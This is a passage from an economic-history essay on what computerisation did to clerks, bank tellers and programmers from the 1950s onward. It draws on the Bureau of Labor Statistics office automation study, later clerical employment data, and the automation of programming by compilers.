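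The women who moved into programming and engineering had a combination of advantages that few workers displaced by a machine have. Most were graduates in jobs graded below their education, and they already understood what the calculations were for. The adders of the Tables Project had neither advantage, and the project's planners had designed the work so that they would not need to understand it. The adders far outnumbered the fifteen colleagues who went to Washington, and their schooling and tasks were closer to those of the clerks whose payroll and billing work companies began to computerise in the 1950s.

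## What happened to clerks in the first offices to install computers?

Office work overtook scientific calculation as the main use of electronic computers in the mid-1950s, according to *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator*, a history of early business computing. Historians know much more about what happened to the clerks who had done that work than about what happened to most human computers. In 1957 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began planning a study of 20 offices that had installed large computers. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) used the companies' personnel records to report what happened to about 2,800 employees.

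### Tracing the staff for 18 months

The 20 offices belonged to some of the largest companies in the country. Seven were insurers, and the others included utilities, airlines, and steel and chemical companies. Three offices installed their computers in 1954, nine in 1955 and eight in 1956. A computer of this size cost more than $1 million to buy or more than $25,000 a month to rent. The study included over half of the companies that then used large computers for clerical work, so it represents early adopters well. The offices had about 4,000 employees on average. Nineteen had used punched-card machines for years, and one went straight from a mostly manual system to a computer.

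The Bureau's staff identified the departments whose work moved to the computer and compared each employee's position six months before the machine arrived with their position a year after. Eighteen offices could supply these records, which covered 2,815 people, 53 percent of them women. Nearly half of the employees did routine clerical work, such as copying entries into records, checking them or working out figures. Almost two-fifths operated office machines, mostly punched-card equipment. Most of the others were supervisors, managers or accountants.

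These departments were a small part of each office, averaging about 5 percent of the staff in the 15 offices with the necessary figures. Most clerks still did work that no computer had taken over.

### What managers wanted

Managers at 11 of the 20 offices ranked saving clerical labour as their most important aim. By this they meant getting more work from the same staff, not necessarily employing fewer people. Other aims included saving floor space, preparing reports sooner and making fewer mistakes.

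Many jobs became much faster. One insurance office had needed four days to bill 141,000 premiums, and with the computer it billed 200,000 in two days. A manufacturer that had taken five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 employees now prepared one for 4,000 in two days. These figures measure how long a job took from start to finish, not the hours people worked on it, so we can't tell from them how many clerks the machine replaced. Weinberg found no way to measure whether output per person had risen across a whole office.

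Some of the savings came from replacing older machines. One insurer saved $215,000 a year by no longer renting 104 punched-card machines. If it rented its computer, it paid more than $300,000 a year, so it needed more than $85,000 in other savings to cover the rent. Eight offices also used their computers to produce information they had never had before, such as a weekly report on the efficiency of each job in a factory. Producing it added clerical work, which offset part of the saving in labour.

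### A quarter of the jobs, nine layoffs

A year after the computers arrived, employment in the affected departments was about 25 percent lower. The companies had laid off nine people.

| Position one year after installation (percent) | All employees | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 53 | 49 | 68 |
| New position in the same department | 20 | 21 | 14 |
| Moved to another department | 10 | 10 | 9 |
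| Moved to the computer department | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Left the company or on leave | 15 | 18 | 7 |

The departments shrank by attrition, meaning that companies seldom replaced the people who left them. Of the original staff, 427 left the company or went on leave and 331 transferred to other departments, together 27 percent. Employment fell by about 25 percent, so very few people can have come in to take their places. Of the 427, Weinberg counted 328 who quit, 42 who retired or died, 35 who went on leave, 13 who were dismissed and, separately, nine who were laid off.

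Judged by grade and pay, the people who stayed did well. Nearly a third of them had moved to a higher grade within the 18 months, and little more than 1 percent to a lower one. Some of these promotions would have happened without a computer, but Weinberg had no comparison group to show how many. Most companies that moved long-serving employees to lower jobs kept them at their old rate of pay. One insurer transferred a punched-card operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower at the same salary.

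Some losses may not appear in pay records. About 5 percent of the supervisors moved to routine clerical work or machine operation, and Weinberg thought they had probably lost some prestige. Operators of punched-card tabulating machines changed their kind of work more often than most employees did. The majority of those who changed went to older kinds of clerical work that didn't use these machines, including calculating.

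### How companies avoided layoffs

Companies had plenty of time to prepare. They spent an average of 16 months deciding whether to buy a computer and then waited about 15 months for delivery. Testing followed, and some offices ran the old and new systems side by side for months. The whole process took nearly three years on average, and five years at two companies. An official at one large company remarked that the change "never occurs between Friday evening and Monday morning", and the company had far more time to find places for people than it had expected.

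Most of the offices promised that nobody would lose a job or take a pay cut because of the computer. Employees in seven offices heard about the plans a year or more before the machine arrived, and in most they heard one to six months before. At one office employees learned by rumour, and supervisors answered questions as best they could. Firms that nobody studied may have kept silent more often. *Learning to Live With the Computer*, an advice article for firms, recounts that directors often replied "No, don't tell anyone" when a computer manufacturer urged them to explain that some jobs would go and that retirement and people changing jobs would absorb the loss.

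A promise of this kind works only if jobs fall vacant, so many offices cut back hiring throughout the building. When a post had to be filled during the change, one company hired temporary staff, particularly married women, and later gave the jobs to permanent employees from the affected departments. An insurer staffed departments that the computer would reach later with young women and with men likely to be drafted into the Army, because it expected them to leave soon anyway. Another insurer told managers not to move people into jobs that the computer was likely to take over next.

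A hypothetical office with the study's average numbers has 4,000 employees, 200 of them in the affected departments. A cut of 25 percent removes 50 of those 200 jobs. If 15 percent of all staff leave within 18 months, as they did in the affected departments, 30 of the 200 leave voluntarily and the company must find places for another 20. In the same period 570 people leave the rest of the office, so the company can place all 20 and still hire more than 500 people from outside.

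If the computer reached all 4,000 people at once, the same percentage cut would remove 1,000 jobs. Only 600 people would leave in 18 months, so even with no hiring the company would have 400 more employees than it needed, unless its business grew. The small size of the affected departments therefore mattered as much as the companies' good intentions. Generative AI can reach many departments in the same year, which may leave an employer with fewer places to move people.

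Unions influenced the order in which people moved but did not try to stop offices from installing computers. Seven of the offices had union contracts, which usually made length of service a factor in who had to move. The strongest protection was at a railway, which could not reduce a displaced employee's pay or conditions for up to five years after moving them, depending on length of service. One company offered jobs in another city to about 30 people it needed to place. About a quarter accepted, and the company found other work for the rest.

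Older employees gained most from these rules. Only 6 of the 644 people aged 45 and over quit, compared with 322 of the 2,164 younger ones, and none of the older group were laid off. Many of those who quit were young women. Weinberg presumed they were leaving to become housewives, but nobody from the Bureau asked them. The companies benefited from the custom that women quit paid work when they married or had children, as the Army had when its human computers left. Weinberg mentions that a few employees reportedly quit because they disliked their new positions, but gives no number.

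In late 1959, employers, unions and governments agreed to recommend this method. At a meeting in Cologne of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, a committee of 51 people drawn equally from the three groups reached unanimous conclusions on office automation. It found that automation had not yet caused significant dismissals. To keep it that way, the committee suggested planning well ahead, moving staff within the company, encouraging older workers to retire where pensions were adequate, and limiting recruitment. It also noted that companies had generally installed their machines when business was good.

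### Who got the computer jobs

The 20 offices employed 915 people in their new computer departments. About 70 percent planned the work and wrote programs, 23 percent operated the machines, and the rest were managers and supervisors. At one office, operators of the main computer earned $397 to $654 a month, while operators of punched-card machines earned $245 to $348.

Only 52 of the 915 jobs in the computer departments went to people from the departments whose work the computer had taken over, and most of these 52 had been supervisors, accountants or punched-card operators. The affected departments lost about 700 jobs, a quarter of their total, so the computer departments may have created more jobs in the first year than the affected ones lost. The comparison is rough, because the 915 jobs cover two more offices and many of the programmers were preparing to put further work on the computer.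 Still, most of the clerks missed out because the companies gave the new jobs to other people, not because there were too few jobs.

| Percent of each group | Affected departments | All computer staff | Computer staff hired from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53 | 11 | 10 |
| Under 25 | 28 | 19 | 43 |
| 25 to 34 | 31 | 45 | 55 |
| 35 to 44 | 19 | 26 | 2 |
| 45 and over | 23 | 10 | 0 |
| Did not finish high school | 17 | 5 | 1 |
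| High school or business school | 66 | 42 | 17 |
| Some college, no degree | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| College degree | 7 | 42 | 77 |

The typical recruit to programming was a man between 25 and 34 who had some college education and had worked in accounting or office procedures. More than 80 percent of the computer staff came from inside their companies, but employers considered people from the whole office, not just the departments losing work. Fourteen of the offices tested applicants for programming jobs. The tests mostly measured how quickly someone could learn, using number series, geometrical figures and arithmetic problems. One large insurer tested more than 500 employees for about 100 jobs.

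Computer work did not seem to require a degree. Most offices wanted programmers to know accounting, and very few thought higher mathematics was essential. Programmers usually learned the basics in a four- or five-week course that the company paid for. About 47 percent of the computer staff had never been to college. Yet more than three-quarters of the people companies hired from outside were college graduates. Either managers wanted people they could promote later, or they took a degree as a sign of ability because they had little experience judging programmers.

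Older people could learn programming when companies let them try. One woman of 46, with two years of business school and 30 years at an insurance company, moved from analysing office procedures at $128 a week to senior programming at $180. A correspondence clerk of 47, with a high school education and 28 years of service, became a programmer and went from $129 a week to $162. Weinberg chose these cases because they had gone well, so they show only that success was possible. Some people over 45 hesitated to apply, and many managers thought older staff were slow to adapt. One company promised applicants that their supervisors would never see their test results, which encouraged people who had been out of school for decades.

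Managers said they chose so few women for these better jobs because computers often ran through the evening or night and because women tended to leave. That same high turnover allowed companies to shrink their clerical departments without layoffs. Men outnumbered women in these computer departments by eight to one, about twelve years after six women became the first operators of ENIAC.

In 1958 the Bureau correctly predicted that data processing would become a dynamic source of new jobs, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958* (2022). How good those jobs were depends on which ones are counted. Weinberg left out keypunch operators, who punched data onto cards, even though some of the cards were for the new computers. He had a reason to, since companies had employed keypunch operators long before they had computers. But counting only programmers and computer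 operators made the new work look better paid than it was. Science for the People's later *Workers Face Office Automation* cites a federal study from the 1960s in which 70 percent of the new automated jobs at a large bank were in low grades. One bank also cut the average pay of certain clerks by 22 percent. These figures come from individual banks.

### A boom and a short follow-up

The study took place during the strong economy of 1955 to mid-1957, and Weinberg did not know whether enough people would quit in a recession to make layoffs unnecessary. One company's experience suggests they might not. Its business shrank, and at the end of 1958 it laid off some employees whose work the computer had taken over, choosing them by length of service and giving them severance pay. These layoffs came too late to be among the nine. Unemployment among clerical workers rose from 2.8 percent in 1957 to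 4.4 percent in 1958.

The count also missed people because the Bureau traced only those who were in the affected departments six months before the computer arrived. A temporary worker hired after that date who left when the contract ended would not appear among the layoffs. Nobody followed the 328 people who quit to see whether they found other work. Some managers told the Bureau that many job changes happened after the first year, and most companies were planning to use their computers for more work. The study also left out government offices, firms with smaller computers, which were much more numerous, and competitors without computers that may have lost business to firms that had them.

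At the time, Commentary's *Automation and the State* complained that the positions of file clerks and accountants "evaporate every time a computer enters an office". The complaint was partly right, since about a quarter of the positions in the affected departments of Weinberg's offices disappeared. But it left out that most of the people who had held them stayed employed.

The social scientist Ida Hoos studied questions that personnel records could not settle. Her research covered 20 organisations in the San Francisco area, including banks, railways and the government agencies that Weinberg had excluded. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implications of Automation and Other Technological Developments* (1962) lists among her subjects the effects on work groups, supervisors, older workers and people who had to transfer. In *The Sociological Impact of Automation in the Office* (1960), Hoos told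 specialists in mathematical management methods that they and social scientists had been slow to learn from each other, though she thought the specialists were beginning to see that their work had social consequences.

The difference in method matters because an employee who kept the same grade and salary counts as unharmed in Weinberg's tables. Hoos also looked at what happened to the job, the people around it and the chance of promotion. The Bureau collected no data on what employees thought, but its interviews with managers support her decision to study these things. At one insurance company, supervisors who felt they had lost status were reluctant to explain their procedures to the new computer department. Other companies struggled to place well-paid staff in other departments without blocking the promotion of people already there. An employee who expected to become a section head might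 have had to wait behind a transferred supervisor, and no record would have shown that loss.

The largest loss may have been to people these companies never hired. Between December 1953 and December 1957, total employment in 17 of the offices grew by 7 percent, while the number of clerical workers nationwide grew by about 15 percent. Six of the offices grew by at least 15 percent, seven grew more slowly and four shrank. Computers can directly explain only a small part of the 8-percentage-point gap. If the affected departments had 5 percent of the staff and lost a quarter of their jobs, total employment fell by only about 1.25 percent. Some of the rest may have come from earlier machines, from managers hiring less before the computers arrived, or from differences between these companies and other employers.

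The figures therefore suggest that these offices hired fewer people than they would have without computers, but not how many fewer. Estimates of AI's effect on young workers since 2022 have the same problem. In the 1950s, a school-leaver whom an insurer with a computer did not hire could probably get a clerical job at a company without one. About 9.6 million Americans, one worker in seven, had clerical jobs in February 1960, and the number was still growing faster than the workforce.

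## Why did clerical employment grow until about 1980 and then fall?

Clerical work was growing long before offices had computers, and it kept growing for about 25 years after they arrived. Paschell and Willis's *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (1958), a Bureau of Labor Statistics career bulletin, put clerical workers at 1 in 20 American workers in 1910, 1 in 10 in 1940 and 1 in 7 in 1958. NBER's *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022) covers a slightly different group, office and administrative support workers. Their share of employment rose from less than 12 percent in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980, then fell back to its 1950s level by 2019.

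### What rose and what fell

The height of the peak depends on who counts as a clerk. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), a review for a federal employment commission, put the clerical share of employment in 1980 at 19.6 percent, or just over 19 million people. That is higher than the figure based on the 1980 census categories, mostly because the review included 1.7 million cashiers, whom the census had moved to sales.

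The clerical share of employment fell from 17 to 13 percent after 1980, but the number of clerical workers probably rose. Total employment needed to grow by only about 30 percent to offset the lower share, and American employment grew by more than half between 1980 and 2019.

Some occupations did lose most of their jobs. By 1980 only about 3,300 people in the country still operated tabulating machines. Secretaries were then the largest clerical occupation, with more than 4 million people. Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* reports about 1.8 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2023, not counting those who work for lawyers and doctors. The number of typists and word processors fell from 250,000 around 2000 to about 45,000. Some of the old work continues under other titles, such as human resources and compliance, so the official count exaggerates the decline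 of office administration.

In the mid-1980s, clerical and secretarial workers were also 17 to 18 percent of the workforce in Britain and 16 percent in France, so causes specific to the United States probably don't fully explain the peak.

### Faster work, more reports

General economic growth accounts for most of the increase in clerical jobs in the years around the peak. American employers added 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982, and the Hunts calculated that about 3 million would have been added if clerical work had grown only as fast as all other jobs. Another 600,000 came from the faster growth of industries that employ many clerks. At most 450,000 came from employers using more clerks for every hundred workers. If computers had been replacing clerks on a large scale, this ratio should have fallen. The Hunts found a fall in only a few industries, notably finance, and even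 there industry growth added more than six times as many clerical jobs as the falling ratio removed.

This breakdown doesn't explain why employers kept so many clerks when each bill or report took less of a clerk's time. One possible reason is that demand for this work was elastic. Suppose a computer halves the clerical labour in a management report. The machine costs money too, so the price of the report falls by 40 percent rather than 50. If *e* is the price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price, then:

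new clerical labour ÷ old clerical labour = 0.5 × (1 ÷ 0.6)^*e*

At an elasticity of 1.5, managers order 2.15 times as many reports and clerical employment rises by about 8 percent. At 0.5, they order 1.29 times as many and employment falls by about 35 percent. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.36.

Elasticity can change as prices fall. A manager who has only a yearly sales report may pay for a monthly one when the price drops, and later for a weekly one, but would have little use for an hourly one at any price. Clerical employment could therefore rise with the first price cuts and fall with later ones, even if the technology improved at a constant pace. This would fit the turn around 1980, but it is hard to test because offices rarely sell their reports and economists have no good measure of what an office produces.

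Managers also began to want new kinds of information. Mark, a senior official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, noted in *Technological change and employment* (1987) that computers made it practical to prepare reports and analyses that managers had thought desirable but too costly. Paschell and Willis had already given this as one reason for buying computers in 1958, and eight of Weinberg's 20 offices used theirs this way. Some of this is ordinary elastic demand, since the reports became cheaper. But a firm that reorganises around weekly figures needs more figures at any given price. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, managers would have to want about 55 percent more reports at the new price for all the clerks to keep their jobs.

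The Hunts thought that many kinds of goods and services were coming to need more information per unit. They also pointed out that making work easier can create more of it, as when redrafting on a word processor takes so little effort that people ask for several redrafts.

Osterman (1986), in *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, looked for these effects in a national survey of computer installations by industry. On net, computers substantially reduced the employment of clerks and managers between 1972 and 1978. The loss was largest in the first few years after installation, and employment of both groups then rose again. Osterman took this as support for the idea that firms reorganise after they computerise and need more people to run the new organisation.

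The result is compatible with the growth in clerical jobs over the same years, because computers could have held back hiring in the industries that used them most while the rest of the economy added clerks. The timing of the recovery matters more for forecasting, because anyone who measured only the first few years would have overestimated the lasting loss. But industries that bought many computers may have differed from the others in ways that also affected hiring, and six years is a short time to complete a reorganisation.

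### Forecasts and outcomes

In 1958 Paschell and Willis expected computers to slow the growth of clerical employment but not to cause mass displacement. They thought the effects would be small for several years because firms took a long time to choose, install and test a machine. They expected clerks who sorted, filed or ran calculating and billing machines to lose most, and those who used judgement or dealt with the public to lose least. They also expected high turnover to keep providing thousands of openings.

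This forecast held up well for two decades, though the slowdown may have come later than Paschell and Willis expected. In the Hunts' figures, the clerical share rose on almost a straight line from 1940 to 1970 and slowed only a little in the 1970s. Paschell and Willis were wrong on two details. They thought that stenographers, who take dictation in shorthand, would be little affected, but the occupation later almost disappeared. They also thought that night shifts on the computers and fewer part-time jobs might reduce the proportion of women, but it increased. The National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987), a later version of the Hunts' work, shows that women rose from just over 60 percent of clerical workers in 1950 to nearly 80 percent in 1980.

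Other people were far more alarmed. In 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson in a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, that computers joined to automatic machinery would soon produce almost unlimited goods with fewer and fewer workers. They proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. Congress set up a national commission on automation the same year. It reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work as a whole, and it blamed weak demand for most of the unemployment of the time.

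Clerical employment grew over the next twenty years, in line with the commission's view. Riche (1982), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, recalled frequent predictions that computers would eliminate millions of clerical job opportunities. Mark counted 20 million clerical workers in 1986, about twice as many as in 1960. Their number had grown by 40 percent since 1972, compared with 33 percent for all jobs.

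The argument resumed in the 1980s, when cheap microprocessors brought computers onto office desks. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Leontief and Duchin modelled the whole economy up to 2000 as a table of what each industry buys from the others and how many workers of each kind it needs. They predicted that computers would reduce clerical work much more than the Bureau expected, but they did not expect dramatic unemployment if the economy moved smoothly from old technologies to new ones.

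The Hunts objected to how Leontief and Duchin had built the forecast. It assumed that word processors alone would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500 percent. The Hunts traced this figure to a short, unsigned article in a trade journal, which was five times as optimistic as the other articles Leontief and Duchin cited. The model also took its forecast of demand from the Bureau, so even a large fall in the cost of office work did not change how much of it people bought. With demand fixed, a rise in productivity must reduce the number of jobs.

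J. David Roessner, another forecaster whose work the Hunts reviewed, expected voice input and artificial intelligence to cut clerical jobs in banking and insurance sharply during the 1990s. The Hunts asked whether anybody would base policy on forecasts of a technology that laboratories had been working on since the 1950s. They found "no persuasive evidence" of a significant decline and expected clerical jobs to grow at about the average rate, or slightly more slowly, over the following ten years. They expected routine "back office" work to grow much more slowly.

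The Hunts were right that the pessimists had left out demand and exaggerated the speed of change. But the clerical share of employment had already stopped rising by 1986, and the Hunts could not tell whether this was a lasting change or an effect of the recession. They were confident that the number of secretaries would increase. The pessimists were right about the direction. The clerical share did fall a long way, but this took decades and did not bring mass unemployment. The Hunts had warned that nobody could predict the country's detailed occupational structure 15 to 20 years ahead.

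### The computer reaches the secretary's desk

The large computers of the 1950s and 1960s left most typing, filing and telephone work to people, but personal computers affected these tasks too. In 1984 fewer than half of American secretaries (46 percent) worked with a computer, but by 1989 more than three-quarters (77 percent) did. Computers made secretaries faster at first, but also let managers type and file for themselves. Manthorpe's mother, a British secretary, took maternity leave in 1982 and returned to find that the bosses had begun to do their own typing.

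When a manager types a letter, the work moves to someone the statistics don't count as a clerk. Faster typing can increase the demand for letters, as in the example above, and still leave fewer jobs for typists, because elastic demand protects clerical jobs only while clerks do the extra work.

The best evidence on how office software changed clerical jobs comes from a later period. Dillender and Forsythe (2019), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, studied more than 8 million online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs, from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. They followed each job title within a firm and recorded when the firm began to ask for a new kind of software, such as a spreadsheet program. Firms that began asking for new software also asked for more education and added tasks similar to those of finance, accounting, legal and management staff.

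Dillender and Forsythe gave two reasons to expect this. People who can use the software well are often better educated and can take on harder work. And if software leaves a clerk with half a day's work, the employer can't easily hire someone for half a day, so it cuts the number of clerks and gives the remaining ones other work as well.

They then compared local labour markets. A booming town might buy more software and also hire more people, which would obscure the effect of the software itself. They therefore used only the part of each area's software use that could be predicted from national trends and the area's past mix of jobs. Where software use was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average area and one in the top sixth, office employment was about 1 percentage point lower, a large effect for occupations with about 13 percent of all jobs. The proportion of office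 workers with a college degree was 2.5 points higher.

Despite the loss of office jobs, total employment in these areas rose by about 1 percentage point of the population, and women with degrees gained all of the increase. Workers without degrees, especially women, lost ground in pay. The new jobs mostly went to people other than those who had lost the chance of an office job.

Job advertisements show what employers asked for, not what clerks did. An employer might also list a program years after the whole office had begun using it. The data start in 2007, when the clerical share had been falling for over 25 years, so they offer little evidence about why the decline began. Dillender and Forsythe expected the share to level off because the remaining tasks were less routine and harder for conventional software to take over. They made that forecast three years before the release of ChatGPT,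 which can attempt many of those tasks.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists often use bank tellers to show that a machine can take over much of a job without reducing the number of people who do it. Between 1985 and 2002 the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), while the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000. The economist James Bessen, who collected the figures, argued that each branch needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, which let banks open more branches. The tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and other products.

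Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 at the counter, and that the average number of tellers in a branch fell from 21 to about 13. Oks also quotes the economist David Autor, who found that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004 while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent.

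These figures better explain a steady number of tellers than a rising one. With a third fewer tellers per branch and 1.4 times as many branches, the number of tellers would have fallen by 7 percent (0.67 × 1.4 = 0.93). The gap between this estimate and the actual rise may come from rural branches or the choice of years. Autor also noted that deregulation had encouraged new branches by lifting limits on where banks could open them. Some of these branches would have opened even if cash machines had not existed, so the example is weaker evidence for elastic demand than it looks.

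In the 1980s the Hunts called the future of tellers "extremely cloudy", because nobody knew whether customers would give up dealing with a person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had to publish a number anyway. Its forecasts for tellers, compared with later counts, were too high each time:

| Starting year | Tellers at the start | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 539,000 | 693,000 in 1995 | 527,000 in 2002 |
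| 2006 | 608,000 | 689,000 in 2016 | about 504,000 in 2016 |
| 2016 | about 504,000 | about 462,000 in 2026 | 339,200 in 2025 |

The counts do not all use the same definition, which may explain part of the first miss but can't explain the other two. In its careers handbook page *Tellers*, which used 2006 figures, the Bureau predicted growth because banks were opening branches in grocery stores and shopping malls and keeping them open longer. It also warned that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run". About 100,000 teller jobs disappeared within ten years.

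Oks blames the smartphone for the fall in teller jobs. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks, but banks still needed branches, whereas banking apps gave customers little reason to visit one. The number of tellers was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, so the financial crisis did not start the fall, and cash machines had been widespread since long before then. Commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30 percent.

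The spread of mobile banking only partly fits the timing of the fall in teller jobs. According to SMU's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* (2025), only the biggest banks had mobile apps in 2010, and about 80 percent of banks had them by 2019. The biggest banks employed a great many tellers, so apps could have had an early effect. But Oks's figures show that the number of full-time tellers fell 29 percent between 2010 and 2016, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the number of branches fell only 5.3 percent between 2012 and 2017. Most of the early loss must therefore have come from branches that stayed open with fewer tellers. Customers depositing cheques by phone could have caused this, and so could better machines in the lobby.

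The Richmond Fed (2025), one of the regional banks of the US central bank, instead attributes branch closures mainly to deposits becoming less profitable. A branch pays for itself partly by attracting savings on which the bank pays little interest. When savers can compare rates and move their money online, the bank has to pay them more or lose them, so the branch earns less. The closures were larger in areas with financially sophisticated customers. In this account, technology reduces the bank's income from deposits as well as changing the teller's tasks. The two explanations are hard to separate because the customers who stopped visiting branches were often the ones who had learned to move their money online.

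People still disagree about how far teller employment has fallen, partly because they count differently. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, has said that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, and Oks replies that there are far fewer. Oks counts only full-time tellers, of whom there were 164,000 in 2022, but about a quarter of tellers worked part time in 2006. With part-timers included, there were 339,200 tellers in 2025, compared with just under 300,000 in 1970 according to Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine*, so Vance may be right about the number. But teller employment rose to about 600,000 between those years and then fell by more than 40 percent, while total US employment has roughly doubled since 1970.

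The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts in *Tellers* (2026) that teller employment will fall a further 13 percent, to 294,500 in 2035. It expects more online banking, machines that can issue cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks that let one teller serve customers in several branches. It still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation.

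## What happened to programmers each time programming was automated?

Programmers wrote the instructions that let computers take over clerical tasks, and engineers soon tried to automate programming too. Their attempts run from compilers in the 1950s to today's AI coding agents. Over that time, American employment in software has grown several hundredfold, but some kinds of programming job have shrunk or disappeared.

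### The job in 1958

Paschell and Willis's 1958 bulletin included a guide to the new occupation of programming for people choosing a career. They estimated that several thousand Americans worked as programmers, many of them at insurance companies, utilities and government agencies. A company with one large computer might employ 10 to 30 programmers, while a company with a medium-sized one might employ only two or three.

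To put a payroll on the computer, a programmer first found out how the payroll clerks did it and which reports managers needed. The programmer then drew a flow chart of the operations, wrote out hundreds or thousands of instructions, and ran the program until it worked. The work could take a few months or more than a year, and the instructions sometimes filled several bulky volumes.

The computer could only follow instructions in its own code. Some companies had a coding clerk convert the programmer's instructions into that code. The official list of occupations classed coding clerks as clerical workers, not programmers. De Prony had divided the work in his calculating office in much the same way. Many other companies always had programmers do their own coding.

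Junior programmers started at between $3,600 and $5,400 a year in 1957, and the most senior earned up to about $12,000. Mary Roberge, an insurance clerk, earned about $2,470 a year. A clerk who could get into programming would therefore have earned much more.

In most fields, companies preferred to train men. Paschell and Willis reported that many employers recognised women's ability to program but were reluctant to pay for their training because, like the managers in Weinberg's study, they expected many women to leave. Women had a better chance in government agencies.

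### Nine instructions or one line

"Automatic programming" was the 1950s name for using a computer to do part of the programmer's work. The most important example was the compiler, a program that translates statements a person can read into machine instructions. IBM released its compiler for the FORTRAN language in 1957.

A simple formula shows what a compiler does. A shell that leaves the ground with upward speed *v* has height *h* = *vt* − ½*gt*² after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An early computer did one operation at a time on numbers it kept in numbered storage locations. In this example, the invented code 10 means fetch a number, 12 means subtract, 13 means multiply and 20 means store. The programmer has put *t* in location 401, *g* in 402, one half in 403 and *v* in 404, and wants the answer in 405.

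| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 10 401 | Fetches *t* |
| 13 401 | Multiplies it by *t* |
| 13 402 | Multiplies the result by *g* |
| 13 403 | Multiplies the result by one half |
| 20 406 | Stores this number in a spare location |
| 10 404 | Fetches *v* |
| 13 401 | Multiplies it by *t* |
| 12 406 | Subtracts the number in the spare location |
| 20 405 | Stores the answer, *h* |

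In FORTRAN the programmer writes one line, in which one asterisk means "multiply" and two mean "to the power of":

`H = V*T - 0.5*G*T**2`

The compiler assigns storage locations, orders the operations and produces the machine instructions. If the programmer later adds data that shifts everything in storage, all nine instructions need new addresses. A person would have to correct them one at a time, but the compiler can produce a new set in a single run.

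Compilers therefore took over all of the coding clerk's job but only part of one of the programmer's four steps. The formula above is wrong for a real shell because it ignores air resistance, but a compiler would translate it without reporting an error. Somebody still had to know which calculation the Army needed and notice when the answers made no sense.

Paschell and Willis expected a modest effect. They wrote that automatic programming and libraries of tested programs had already removed some routine work, and that wider use might reduce the need for some kinds of programmer and require higher qualifications of others. Others hoped for much more. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor recall that FORTRAN, the business language COBOL and the database language SQL all arrived with prominent claims that ordinary people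 would soon write their own programs. They say this never happened, because the hard part was making good decisions about a program and answering for the result, and a simpler notation helped with neither.

### The shortage of the 1960s

After compilers arrived, employers complained for a decade that they could not find enough programmers. Ensmenger (2010), in *Making Programming Masculine*, cites a widely quoted 1967 study that found 100,000 programmers in the United States and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Recruiters gave aptitude tests to people at community centres, and in 1968 a New York computing firm tested inmates at Sing Sing prison and promised them jobs on release. According to Fortune magazine, programming had probably become the best-paid technological occupation in the country.

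The number of computers had grown even faster than the number of programmers. The United States had about 5,400 computers at the start of the 1960s and more than 74,000 by 1970, according to Ensmenger's *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*. Paschell and Willis's staffing figures imply that there were between 3,600 and 8,400 programmers for about 1,000 computers in early 1958, or roughly four to eight per computer. By the late 1960s there were fewer than two per computer. Compilers were only one reason for the decline, since many of the later computers were small and needed few programmers. The occupation still grew at least twelvefold, even though each computer needed less of its labour.

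Cheaper programming also encouraged companies to attempt harder programs. Many had succeeded in computerising clerical work in the 1950s and went on to try factory control, stock planning and help with management decisions. These projects needed a great deal of analysis, which compilers did not speed up. In 1968 a NATO conference made "software crisis" a standard term for projects that ran late, went over budget and were full of errors. American firms spent $7 billion on computers and related equipment in 1969, and twice as much on computer staff and materials.

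Coding merged into programming during these years. Paschell and Willis gave no number for coding clerks, so the number of jobs the compiler eliminated is unknown. It was probably small, because many companies had never employed coding clerks.

### Who got the new jobs

Ensmenger argues that programming began as women's work and that men later made it masculine. The six women who first set up ENIAC are the best-known evidence. A 1967 Cosmopolitan article, "The Computer Girls", said that more than 20,000 women were working as programmers and that employers wanted 20,000 more. In Ensmenger's account, male programmers sought professional status by creating degree courses, societies and certificates, which put women at a disadvantage.

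Aptitude tests had mixed effects on who became a programmer. By 1962 about 80 percent of businesses used one to hire programmers, and half of those used IBM's, according to *Programmer aptitude?* on The Computer Boys, the website for Ensmenger's book about programmers. Many firms tested all their employees, so a stenographer with a good score could become a programmer. But the tests relied on mathematical puzzles, which may have favoured men because they were more likely to have taken mathematics at school. The answers also circulated in college fraternities and men's lodges, according to Stanford's summary of Ensmenger's research.

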